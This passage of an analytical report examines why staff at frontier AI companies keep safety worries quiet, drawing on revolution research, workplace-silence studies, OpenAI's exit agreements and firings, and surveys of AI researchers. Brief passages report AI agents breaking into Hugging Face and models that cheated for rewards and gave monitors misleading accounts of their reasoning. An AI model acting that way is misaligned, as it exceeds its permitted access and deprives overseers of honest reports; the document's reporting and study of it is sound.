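The researchers then repeated the design with 76 students and a deliberately meaningless essay, which they attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who rated it alone gave it grades that averaged between a C and a D, while those who had just read four glowing reviews gave it nearly a B. Once again, those who had praised the essay graded their fellow admirers above the lone critic when the group could see their grades. In private they graded both about equally, so the reviews may have partly persuaded them. In a third study, people took enforcement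 of a norm as a sign that the enforcer truly supported it. If that holds generally, norms can last for as long as groups contain insecure members who need to look loyal, as Kim and Zuckerman Sivan observe in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*.

These experiments are small, and the students chose whether to conform, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. But chance determined whose grades were public, so the change in behavior is hard to explain without some concern for appearances. The effect may also occur only when people are unsure of the right answer. In a pilot with 18 students, the invented tasters praised the vinegar wine, and the students refused to go along. The risks of a new AI model are much more uncertain than the taste of vinegar, so colleagues' opinions may have more influence on how people judge them.

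### Evidence gathered after the fact

A laboratory researcher knows what is in the cup, but there is rarely a comparable record of what people privately thought of a regime before it fell.

Much of Kuran's evidence from Iran comes from accounts people gave after the revolution. Four years before it, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join the Shah's new party, and many later said they had resented having to. But Kuran's own theory gives reason to distrust some of this testimony. He observes that after a revolution it is prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, so people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did.

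The same problem affects a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents from late 1990, which Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern used in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*. Many respondents said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann doubted that they would have said this if the revolution had failed, and called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". Opp replied that survey answers still reveal more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. He also concluded that protesters had overestimated their chances of success, whereas Kuran thought that people in general had underestimated them. Both could be right, since optimists are the most likely to march, but answers collected after the revolution can't settle the question.

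Changing expectations of repression explain many of the same events. Kuran attributes the French and Iranian revolutions largely to governments that became less willing to use force. In Leipzig, each march that ended without bloodshed made the next one look safer, so turnout would have grown even if every East German had known how unpopular the regime was. Many probably had a fair idea, since tens of thousands of their neighbors had left the country that summer and older people remembered the 1953 uprising. On this reading, people already knew that the regime was hated, and they mainly learned from the marches that the police would not shoot.

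Social pressure to join the opposition may also matter less than Kuran supposed. Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, pointed out that Czechoslovaks demonstrated after working hours, when nobody could find out who had stayed home and punish them. People who joined late must have had some other motive, such as relief at being able to say what they thought. Kuran's model includes that motive, as integrity, but the Czechoslovak case leaves little role for a penalty for staying away.

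Experiments can avoid the problem of hindsight by assigning people their private preferences. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) had participants play a game that rewarded them both for following their own preference and for conforming. They gradually changed the preferences until most participants held what had been the minority view. The old behavior persisted after the majority had changed. This shows that people can get stuck as Kuran described, though the participants risked only game payoffs, not prison.

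None of these objections affects Granovetter's arithmetic, because it does not rest on any historical case. You still can't tell from a group's average opinion how close the group is to speaking up. There is also decent experimental evidence that some people publicly punish dissent they privately respect. The claim that mutual misjudgment kept East European regimes in power is plausible but unproven. It is also too easy to defend, because one can always say afterward that a country that erupted had high revolutionary potential and one that stayed quiet had low potential. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure private opinion while people are still under pressure to hide it, as some have tried to do with list experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia.

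### From a regime to a company

Kuran's reason for ignoring the outcome does not hold in a small team, where one person's objection might stop a launch. In a model from Lohmann's reply to Opp and his coauthors, ten people each gain 1 unit if at least three of them act, and anyone who acts loses a random amount between 0 and 1. Even though everyone estimates the odds correctly, the group can settle into a state where each person's probability of acting is zero, about 4%, or about 28%. Caring about the result gives people a reason to act, but they still have to guess what the others will do.

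Employees also have options besides loyalty and revolt, whereas Kuran assumed that people must back one side or the other. An engineer can ask for two more weeks of testing, which is safer for her than opposing the launch and may be all she wants. Managers can grant the request without losing power. Small disagreements can therefore surface one at a time at a company, while under a dictatorship they might build up until the government falls.

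The largest difference between employees of AI companies and East Germans is that employees can quit. East Germans had to flee, and their flight encouraged protest at home. In the interview *What do you think led to the unrest in East Germany?*, the historian Gale Stokes called it very important in leading to the unrest. Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, credited the combination of emigration and demonstrations with bringing down the regime. But a family that abandoned its home to cross the Hungarian border made its opinion of East Germany clear, while a resignation from an AI company might mean fear of the technology, a better offer or a long commute. Colleagues won't know which unless the person who leaves tells them.

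Resignations can also remove the people most likely to speak first. If the one person with a threshold of 0 leaves Granovetter's crowd, the other 99 do nothing. If worried employees keep leaving and less worried ones replace them, the company will eventually be quiet because few people there are worried. A survey of the remaining staff could then find no hidden concern, even if fear of speaking up drove the others out.

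## Why employees keep safety worries to themselves

People hide their views from ordinary employers as well as from repressive governments. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled an important issue they had felt unable to raise with their bosses, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up.

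The 85% figure comes from 40 part-time business students at one university who had volunteered for interviews about when people speak up at work, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate of silence in American offices. The students' reasons for keeping quiet are more useful than the percentage.

### Fear of becoming a troublemaker

Twelve of the 40 people mentioned a fear of being seen as a "troublemaker", a "complainer" or similar, and 11 worried about damaging relationships they relied on. Nine feared retaliation, such as losing their job or a promotion. Eight kept quiet because they didn't want to embarrass or harm somebody else. With so few people, the order of these reasons could easily change in another sample, but social fears came up at least as often as fears about jobs and promotions.

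Milliken and colleagues suggest that employees could fear being labeled troublemakers because the label changes how coworkers treat them. Coworkers who see someone as a troublemaker hear her questions as attacks, leave her out of discussions and become slower to help. Her work then gets worse, which seems to confirm that she was difficult all along. The researchers call this theory speculative, though several of their interviewees described something like it. AI researchers would have similar reasons to worry, since they depend on other teams for data, code and computing time.

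In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken summarize a theory they published in 2000 about how such fears might spread through a whole organization. According to the theory, managers dislike criticism, especially from subordinates, and many assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. They therefore rarely ask for criticism, and they attribute any they receive to resistance to change. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

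Employees may wrongly conclude that their company punishes dissent. In Morrison and Milliken's example, an employee voices dissent and soon afterward doesn't get a promotion. Colleagues link the two events and spread the story, and soon everyone believes that the company punishes critics. This mistake differs from pluralistic ignorance because it concerns how managers will react, not what colleagues think. Morrison and Milliken proposed a theory but didn't test it, and they don't estimate how often employees exaggerate the risk.

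Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs behind this caution in four studies. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, and then used surveys to see whether the same beliefs occurred elsewhere. They ended up with five:

- The boss will take criticism of a practice personally.
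- One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- One shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- One shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the researchers allowed for other explanations. According to a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people don't always experience this reluctance as fear; speaking up can simply seem out of place. These beliefs are hard to correct because someone who never contradicts her boss in a meeting never finds out how he would have reacted. The demand for solid data is a particular problem for AI safety, where the most serious worries concern systems that nobody has built yet.

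A researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind has similarly described a vague fear of talking publicly about risk, which was stronger at OpenAI. In hindsight, he often couldn't identify anything worth being afraid of. For a time he barely cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, yet he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. This is one person's recollection, but his fear is hard to explain by what he stood to lose if he were fired.

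### Exit agreements and dismissals at OpenAI

Some fears had a firmer basis. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, had refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

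Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

The agreements bound people who had left, so they are weak evidence about why current employees kept quiet. Many of those employees may not have known the terms, which were secret. But the agreements must have made departures harder to interpret. If a worried colleague resigned and never criticized the company, those who stayed could reasonably have concluded that she had no criticisms.

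OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for controlling future, more powerful AI. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI could not protect its most important secrets from foreign spies, and shared it with members of the board. The personnel department gave him a formal warning for this. OpenAI later fired him, citing a document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared such documents. OpenAI said his concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

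The company fired three more people around October 1, 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programs. None of them had hidden their views. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post from September 10 in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so.

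OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three former employees mishandled sensitive information. The former employees gave a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied leaking its intellectual property.

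Wang's case involved an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. They wrote that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

OpenAI has not published its evidence. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a memo OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the recommendations the three had made in their letter, such as giving outside auditors continued access.

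Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. The three had criticized the company in public for weeks, and hundreds of their colleagues had signed *Pacing the Frontier* without losing their jobs, which is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't fire people simply for being worried. But the three's work with outsiders may have troubled managers more than their opinions did. A company can also have a genuine complaint about how someone handled information and still pursue it more eagerly because it finds that person a nuisance.

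The vagueness may matter as much to the remaining staff as the true reason. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and no one has published a measurement of this fear. Still, the situation closely resembles Morrison and Milliken's story of the missed promotion. Employees saw three outspoken people lose their jobs and heard no specific explanation. Even if all of OpenAI's accusations are true, some employees will suspect that the real offense was being outspoken. Others may not know which conversations with outsiders are still safe, and so avoid them all.

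### Problems that everyone knows about

Employees can keep quiet about an open secret for reasons other than fear. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet indicated that coworkers also knew about the problem and were reluctant to raise it. The researchers counted an answer only if the person gave some evidence for it, such as remarks coworkers had made in private.

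This is weak evidence that open secrets are more common at work than pluralistic ignorance, because the interviews could hardly have detected pluralistic ignorance. Someone who wrongly believed that she was alone in her concern would have been counted among the other eight, and nobody interviewed her coworkers to check whether they shared it.

In *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019), Insiya Hussain and colleagues tested another reason why open secrets last. They surveyed employees and managers in working teams and ran two experiments. People were less likely to raise an issue when they believed their coworkers had the same information, because they felt less personally responsible for passing it on. The effect was stronger when those coworkers were on good terms with management, since the coworkers could easily raise the issue themselves.

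Even if employees are less likely to report a flaw when others also know about it, managers are not necessarily less likely to hear of it. Suppose an engineer who alone knows about a flaw has a 60% chance of reporting it. If five engineers know and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If each has only a 10% chance, it falls to 41%. Sharing the information therefore makes a warning less likely only if each person's chance of reporting drops enough to outweigh the larger number of people who could report. Even when one engineer does report the flaw, managers may mistake a worry shared by all five for one person's preoccupation.

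No one has published a comparable study of an AI company. The conditions for diffusion of responsibility seem to exist, though, because frontier companies have specialist safety teams with access to senior leaders, and an engineer on another team could easily assume that those specialists know whatever she knows. Diffusion of responsibility adds little to explaining why few departing OpenAI employees told anyone about their exit agreements, which many of them had read, because the agreements themselves threatened people who talked.

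### Misreading the people in the room

Corporate boards provide some of the clearest evidence of pluralistic ignorance at work. For *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005), James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for it, at medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, its directors tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their doubts about its strategy. Directors who made this mistake were less likely to voice their doubts in meetings, and their companies were more likely to keep the failing strategy. Friendships between directors reduced the problem, presumably because friends talk outside the boardroom.

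Unlike most research on workplace silence, this study compared people's own concerns with what they thought their colleagues' concerns were. It also linked the gap to a decision the company made. The directors may have overstated their concerns, though, since few would want to tell a researcher that they had been happy with a failing strategy. And a company may stick with a bad strategy for reasons that also keep its directors quiet, such as a domineering chief executive.

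In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy found that people at different ranks in Nokia misread each other. They conducted 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts to find out why Nokia lost the smartphone market to Apple and others. Top managers feared competitors and investors, while middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting.

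At Nokia, top and middle managers hid information that they needed from each other. Top managers pressed for faster results without revealing how seriously they took the threat from the iPhone. Middle managers knew that Nokia's software was in trouble but kept quiet or gave optimistic reports. Many top managers lacked the technical background to recognize that these reports were misleading, so they made promises that the engineers could not keep.

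The interviewees were explaining a famous failure after the fact, so their accounts have the same weakness as the Leipzig survey. It is more comfortable to remember being too frightened to warn the boss than to remember missing the problem. Many of Nokia's rivals also lost to Apple, and presumably they didn't all have the same management problems. The study is still persuasive about how bad news fails to reach the top of a hierarchy, because people at both levels described the same exchanges from opposite sides.

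The best hint of similar misreading at AI companies comes from a forecast. In a 2025 online debate, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at AI companies were willing to publicly ask everyone, including their own employers, to stop. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories made a much milder request, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed many people in the meantime, so this doesn't prove him wrong. But anyone who had used his estimate to guess how many colleagues would sign any public warning would have been too low by a factor of more than 20.

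### Who joins, who leaves and why others stay

Hiring can lower the share of worried people at a company, just as resignations can. Suppose an AI company offers jobs to 100 engineers who are worried about extinction and 100 who are not. If 60 of the worried engineers decline and everyone else accepts, 29% of the new staff are worried. If half of the worried staff later resign in frustration, the share falls to 17%.

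An OpenAI researcher wrote that many people who take extinction risk seriously refuse to join the company, and that those who do join often find the work stressful and leave. In his experience, most of those who left felt unhappy or sidelined. At the time, he knew of only one person, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had even arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and the researcher thought the circumstances were complicated.

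He also doubted that a taboo was needed to explain why colleagues don't settle their disagreements about the end of the world. Most people see their work as just a job, and care more about their families, their pay and whether their coworkers are pleasant. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and newcomers from Google or Amazon tended to bring the culture of those companies with them. On this account, much of the silence at AI companies comes from indifference, not from hidden worries that a survey could uncover.

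Others answered that OpenAI had not always been like this. If worried people now stay away, and those already inside feel sidelined until they leave, the company has filtered them out, whether or not anybody planned it. That seems a fair description of the effect. But there are no published figures on how many people decline jobs at AI companies because of risk, and one participant in the discussion warned that people can always imagine a subtler filter when they find no sign of the obvious ones. Companies already have the names of people who turned down offers, and asking them would help.

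The most common reason worried employees stay seems to be that they think their company is more responsible than whoever would take its place. A leading company can lobby for sensible laws, spend money on precautions that a rival would skip, and show others that those precautions are affordable. If it fell behind, a more reckless competitor would have that influence instead. An employee who believes this may not share her worries publicly because criticism would help the competitor.

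The argument could be right about one company, but if employees of four companies each believe that theirs is the most responsible, at least three of the four groups are wrong. Salaries and equity give all these employees a motive to accept the argument, so their belief in it is weak evidence that it is true.

What employees do about their worries can also depend on what they believe people at other companies think. One Anthropic researcher who considers the current pace of AI development "incredibly reckless" has said that his work on making models more capable is probably still good on balance, because it gives Anthropic more influence. He added that he would probably quit if he thought large fractions of people at rival companies shared his view and would act on it, but he did not think they would. If people at several companies reason this way and all underestimate one another, they will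 keep working in a race that they would have been willing to leave together. Nobody has measured whether they do underestimate one another, and agreeing with a colleague at a rival company does not mean being willing to resign alongside them.

### The case for speaking publicly, and the case against

In 2025, safety staff at frontier AI companies disagreed with outside critics about how open the staff should be. The critics had asked employees who would prefer a ban on superhuman AI over the current race to say so publicly.

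Critics argued that governments look to AI company employees to judge how worried to be. When some politicians hear that experts fear extinction, they ask whether those experts want to stop, and take their silence to mean that the danger can't be so serious. Companies also cite their safety researchers as a reason to let risky work continue, so a researcher who says nothing in public appears to approve of it. One critic thought that if a dozen respected people at a single company spoke plainly, their colleagues, and eventually their executives, could find it easier to do the same.

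The Google DeepMind researcher disagreed, partly because he thought a ban was politically unrealistic and that there were better policies to push for. He also expected public statements to reduce his influence, because senior managers might come to see safety staff as radicals who cause trouble with the press, and then stop listening to them about technical decisions. He did not expect the company to fire anyone for a blunt remark on a podcast, although it might stop approving that person's interviews. To change minds inside a company, he suggested a well-argued internal memo. He also asked critics to remember that someone who stays quiet may simply disagree with them.

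He conceded that people who listened to his interviews might draw some wrong conclusions about his views. This problem is easy to underestimate because it grows as more people make the same choice. If 30 researchers each tone down their public statements to protect their influence, each sees 29 colleagues who seem calm. Even if all 30 are acting sensibly and none is afraid to speak, together they make worry look rarer than it is. Internal memos avoid this only if enough people sign them.

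The critics' proposal could produce the opposite error. Another participant pointed out that once safety researchers are expected to make public declarations, some will feel pressure to declare more than they believe. Colleagues would then overestimate support for a ban, and people with milder views would keep quiet. However, the researchers who spoke up during the debate did not sound coerced. Several employees of frontier companies volunteered their support for a pause or slowdown, and an OpenAI employee who opposed the idea defended a colleague's right to call for it.

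### Researchers with the power to speak

Some employees keep quiet because they feel powerless to change anything. In the 2003 interviews, ten of the 40 people thought raising their concern would make no difference. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. According to NYU Stern, all three studies pointed to a sense of powerlessness as a key reason employees withhold concerns.

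Top AI researchers have considerable power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they openly criticize their employers online. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

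Such criticism can also work. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers attacked it. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting it. The company attributed its policies to what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also under political pressure, so it is hard to know how much influence the researchers had. But an employee who watched these events would have less reason than most to think speaking up is futile.

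This is strong evidence that not everyone at these companies is too frightened to talk, but it is weaker evidence about the typical employee, because Curi describes a small elite. A recruiter, or a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job, cannot count on another offer within a week. Even the elite have a lot to lose if much of their pay is in unvested equity.

People may also find some worries much easier to voice than others. Posting that AI might kill everyone offends no particular colleague, and by the autumn of 2026 such posts were common enough not to seem strange. In the 2003 interviews, the subject people most often felt unable to raise was a boss or coworker's poor performance, mentioned by 15 of the 40. A researcher who has said publicly that she fears extinction may still hesitate to tell a colleague that his safety test is badly designed.

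## What is known about hidden concern at AI companies

No published study has measured both how worried the staff of a frontier AI company are and how worried they think their colleagues are. Without such a study, nobody can show or rule out pluralistic ignorance at these companies. The existing evidence comes from interviews, news reports and surveys. The interviews and news reports cover staff at these companies but don't show how many of them are worried, and most respondents to the larger academic surveys worked elsewhere.

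### Worries that staff shared in private

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of advanced AI, which the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of these employees told Gladstone in confidence. One complained that their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their company had no adequate way to contain an AGI, even though the company expected to build one soon. According to the report, many technical staff also privately judged that their companies' security would not stop a skilled and persistent attacker from stealing the models.

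Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they did. The Google DeepMind researcher in the 2025 debate gave much the same reason for restraint. An employee could reason this way even if she knew what her colleagues thought, so this reasoning isn't a sign of pluralistic ignorance.

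The interviews are good evidence that some employees had serious worries they kept from the public, but much weaker evidence of how many did. The 200 interviewees include experts from outside the companies, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to someone writing about the dangers of AI. The interviews also don't establish that the worries were hidden inside the companies. An employee who would never call a journalist may still complain openly to colleagues about security, and Aschenbrenner, by his account, put his complaint about OpenAI's security in a memo.

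By November 2026, such worries had been reported in the press. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In training, models had become better at cheating to earn rewards, and the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading account of it. Some insiders expected researchers to solve these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Several employees also felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

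Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the thousands of people who work at AI companies, and "many employees" is their impression, not a count. But that impression is a second-order belief, and it doesn't fit pluralistic ignorance well. Someone who wrongly thought she was almost alone would have told Mills that hardly anyone shared her worry. These sources described a debate that their colleagues were already having, partly in public. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Still, people who talk to reporters may have unusually worried friends, or may want their side to sound large.

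The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has collected six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from inside frontier AI and big technology companies. Not all of them concern the most capable models. For example, one whistleblower's reports contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. The collection gives a good idea of what insiders complain about once they decide to speak, but not of how many others stayed quiet. Former employees might have provided some of the missing information, but OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged many of them from speaking. AIWI cites an estimate that the agreements bound more than 500 people.

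### Silence in meetings

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). More than half (54%) had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% said they feared losing equity.

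The 82% is close to the 85% of employees from ordinary industries who recalled a similar silence in interviews by Milliken and colleagues. The questions differed and neither sample is reliable, but the comparison doesn't suggest that AI workers are unusually quiet.

Even rare silence could also produce such a figure. Suppose a person holds back a concern in one out of every 100 meetings. After 170 meetings, which many office workers would attend in a year, there is an 82% chance that she has done it at least once and a 51% chance that she has done it more than once. The second figure is close to the survey's 54%. So we would expect results like these if people held something back once or twice a year, although some of the 54% may do it every week.

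Because of the survey's wording, an engineer who noticed that a demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy would count the same as one who thought a model could help somebody build a weapon. Nearly a quarter of respondents believed their company overstated what its AI could do, so a fair number of the unspoken concerns may have been about exaggeration rather than danger.

"AI workers" is also a broad term. The figure applies to frontier companies only if a good share of the respondents worked at one, and to AI workers in general only if the agency did not mainly recruit discontented workers. The agency could also benefit commercially from a striking result. Many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and a marketing agency can sell companies help with that problem.

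In the same survey, 72% said they would personally support a pause on AI capability. That figure measures private concern, while the 82% indicates that people had sometimes expressed less concern than they felt. Neither figure measures what respondents thought their colleagues believed.

### Why surveys of AI researchers disagree

Academic surveys are far better documented, but they seem at first to contradict one another. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,718 people wrote an answer and only 3.4% of them named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

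AI Impacts, where Katja Grace is lead researcher, got a very different result in its survey of 2,778 researchers, described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Half of the researchers estimated at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

The same person could have given both surveys' answers, even though the first could be cited to claim that AI researchers don't worry about extinction and the second to claim that they are terrified of it. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 95% chance that it will flood elections with misinformation. She might well name misinformation as her biggest worry, because it is nearly certain and has already begun, and still answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction.

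The open question doesn't suggest an answer to respondents, but it allows only one worry, so a researcher who is very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about war would not count toward the 3.4%. A question about the probability of extinction would include that researcher's concern, but it would also include answers from people who had never considered the matter before taking the survey.

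Researchers who give the same probability of extinction from AI may also differ in how much it worries them. If two researchers both say 5%, one may find that intolerable while the other accepts it for the sake of curing diseases. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. Someone in the 87% could still give extinction a 5% chance.

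Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought it took an existential-risk perspective for granted. Respondents had to assume for some questions that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ.

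Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She has a point, because the UCL question could only identify people for whom extinction came first.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They sorted them by hand into 51 categories, and using more categories makes each one smaller. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were all separate categories. Together with existential risk, they come to as much as 10.4%, which is about level with malicious use at the top of the list but still far from a hidden majority. The true total may be somewhat lower, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, likewise writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*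 that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

Both surveys also had low response rates. The UCL survey's was 7.6%, and AI Impacts heard from roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers it contacted. The share of those 20,000 who would put the risk at 5% or more could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to 93%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone cannot narrow the range. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who are keen to be heard. Dietterich's refusal suggests that some skeptics decline on principle.

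The UCL survey's more serious limitation, for judging the staff of frontier companies, is that 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Karanam reports that the 3% figure was much the same in academia and industry, which is some reason to think it would hold at a frontier company too, but "industry" includes thousands of firms that only use AI or build small models. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who did not), and people who work on AGI probably consider it inevitable more often than professors do. The answers also date from June and July 2024, two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

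### Agreement that costs nothing

Surveys that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement tend to find a lot of concern. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, found that a strong majority thought the field should prioritize AI safety research. This is easy to agree with because the statement does not mention what anyone would have to give up.

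Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. A person may consistently think that the risk deserves attention and that the loudest people exaggerate it. But a journalist who reported only one of her answers could describe her as either worried or skeptical.

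The same difficulty arises with individual employees of frontier companies. One participant in the 2025 debate, who worked on making OpenAI's models more capable, wrote that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity and very much worth worrying about. But this employee thought the chance of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, felt good about the work at OpenAI, and would not support a ban or a pause. The employee might answer "extinction" to the UCL question, give a number near zero for risk in the coming decades, and answer "no" to a question about a pause. A company that asked only one of these questions in a survey would misclassify such employees, as would colleagues who heard only one of the answers.

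### Disagreement or unfamiliarity

If most of the staff at a frontier company really are unworried, they may have considered the arguments about AI risk and rejected them, or they may never have thought much about them. Field studied a similar question by asking the experts how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

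The experts who knew the term less well were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

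Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This may be true, but the correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. And Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through an AI safety fellowship, so they were bound to know the vocabulary and likely to be worried.

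Field's own experiment also counts against the idea that people are calm mainly because they don't know the arguments. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants who read the warnings did not become clearly more worried than the others. A fifteen-minute survey can't give someone a real knowledge of a field, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Still, if the idea were right, reading a warning should have made some visible difference.

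Fewer than 20 of the experts worked in industry, so these results can't settle whether unworried staff at a frontier company have weighed the risk or ignored it. Asking those staff the same questions would be a better way to find out than asking how worried they are.

So far, the main testimony that employees are indifferent comes from the OpenAI researcher who thought the silence could be explained without a taboo. He wrote that most people have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading, and compared his colleagues to Amazon employees, who probably have no strong opinions on the future of delivery drones. Another participant in the discussion objected that nobody can be as indifferent to a technology that might kill them as they can be to a drone. A third replied that being affected by something is different from having an opinion about it, let alone voicing that opinion or acting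 on it. The reply seems right, since most people have a great deal at stake in their central bank's policies but could not describe them.

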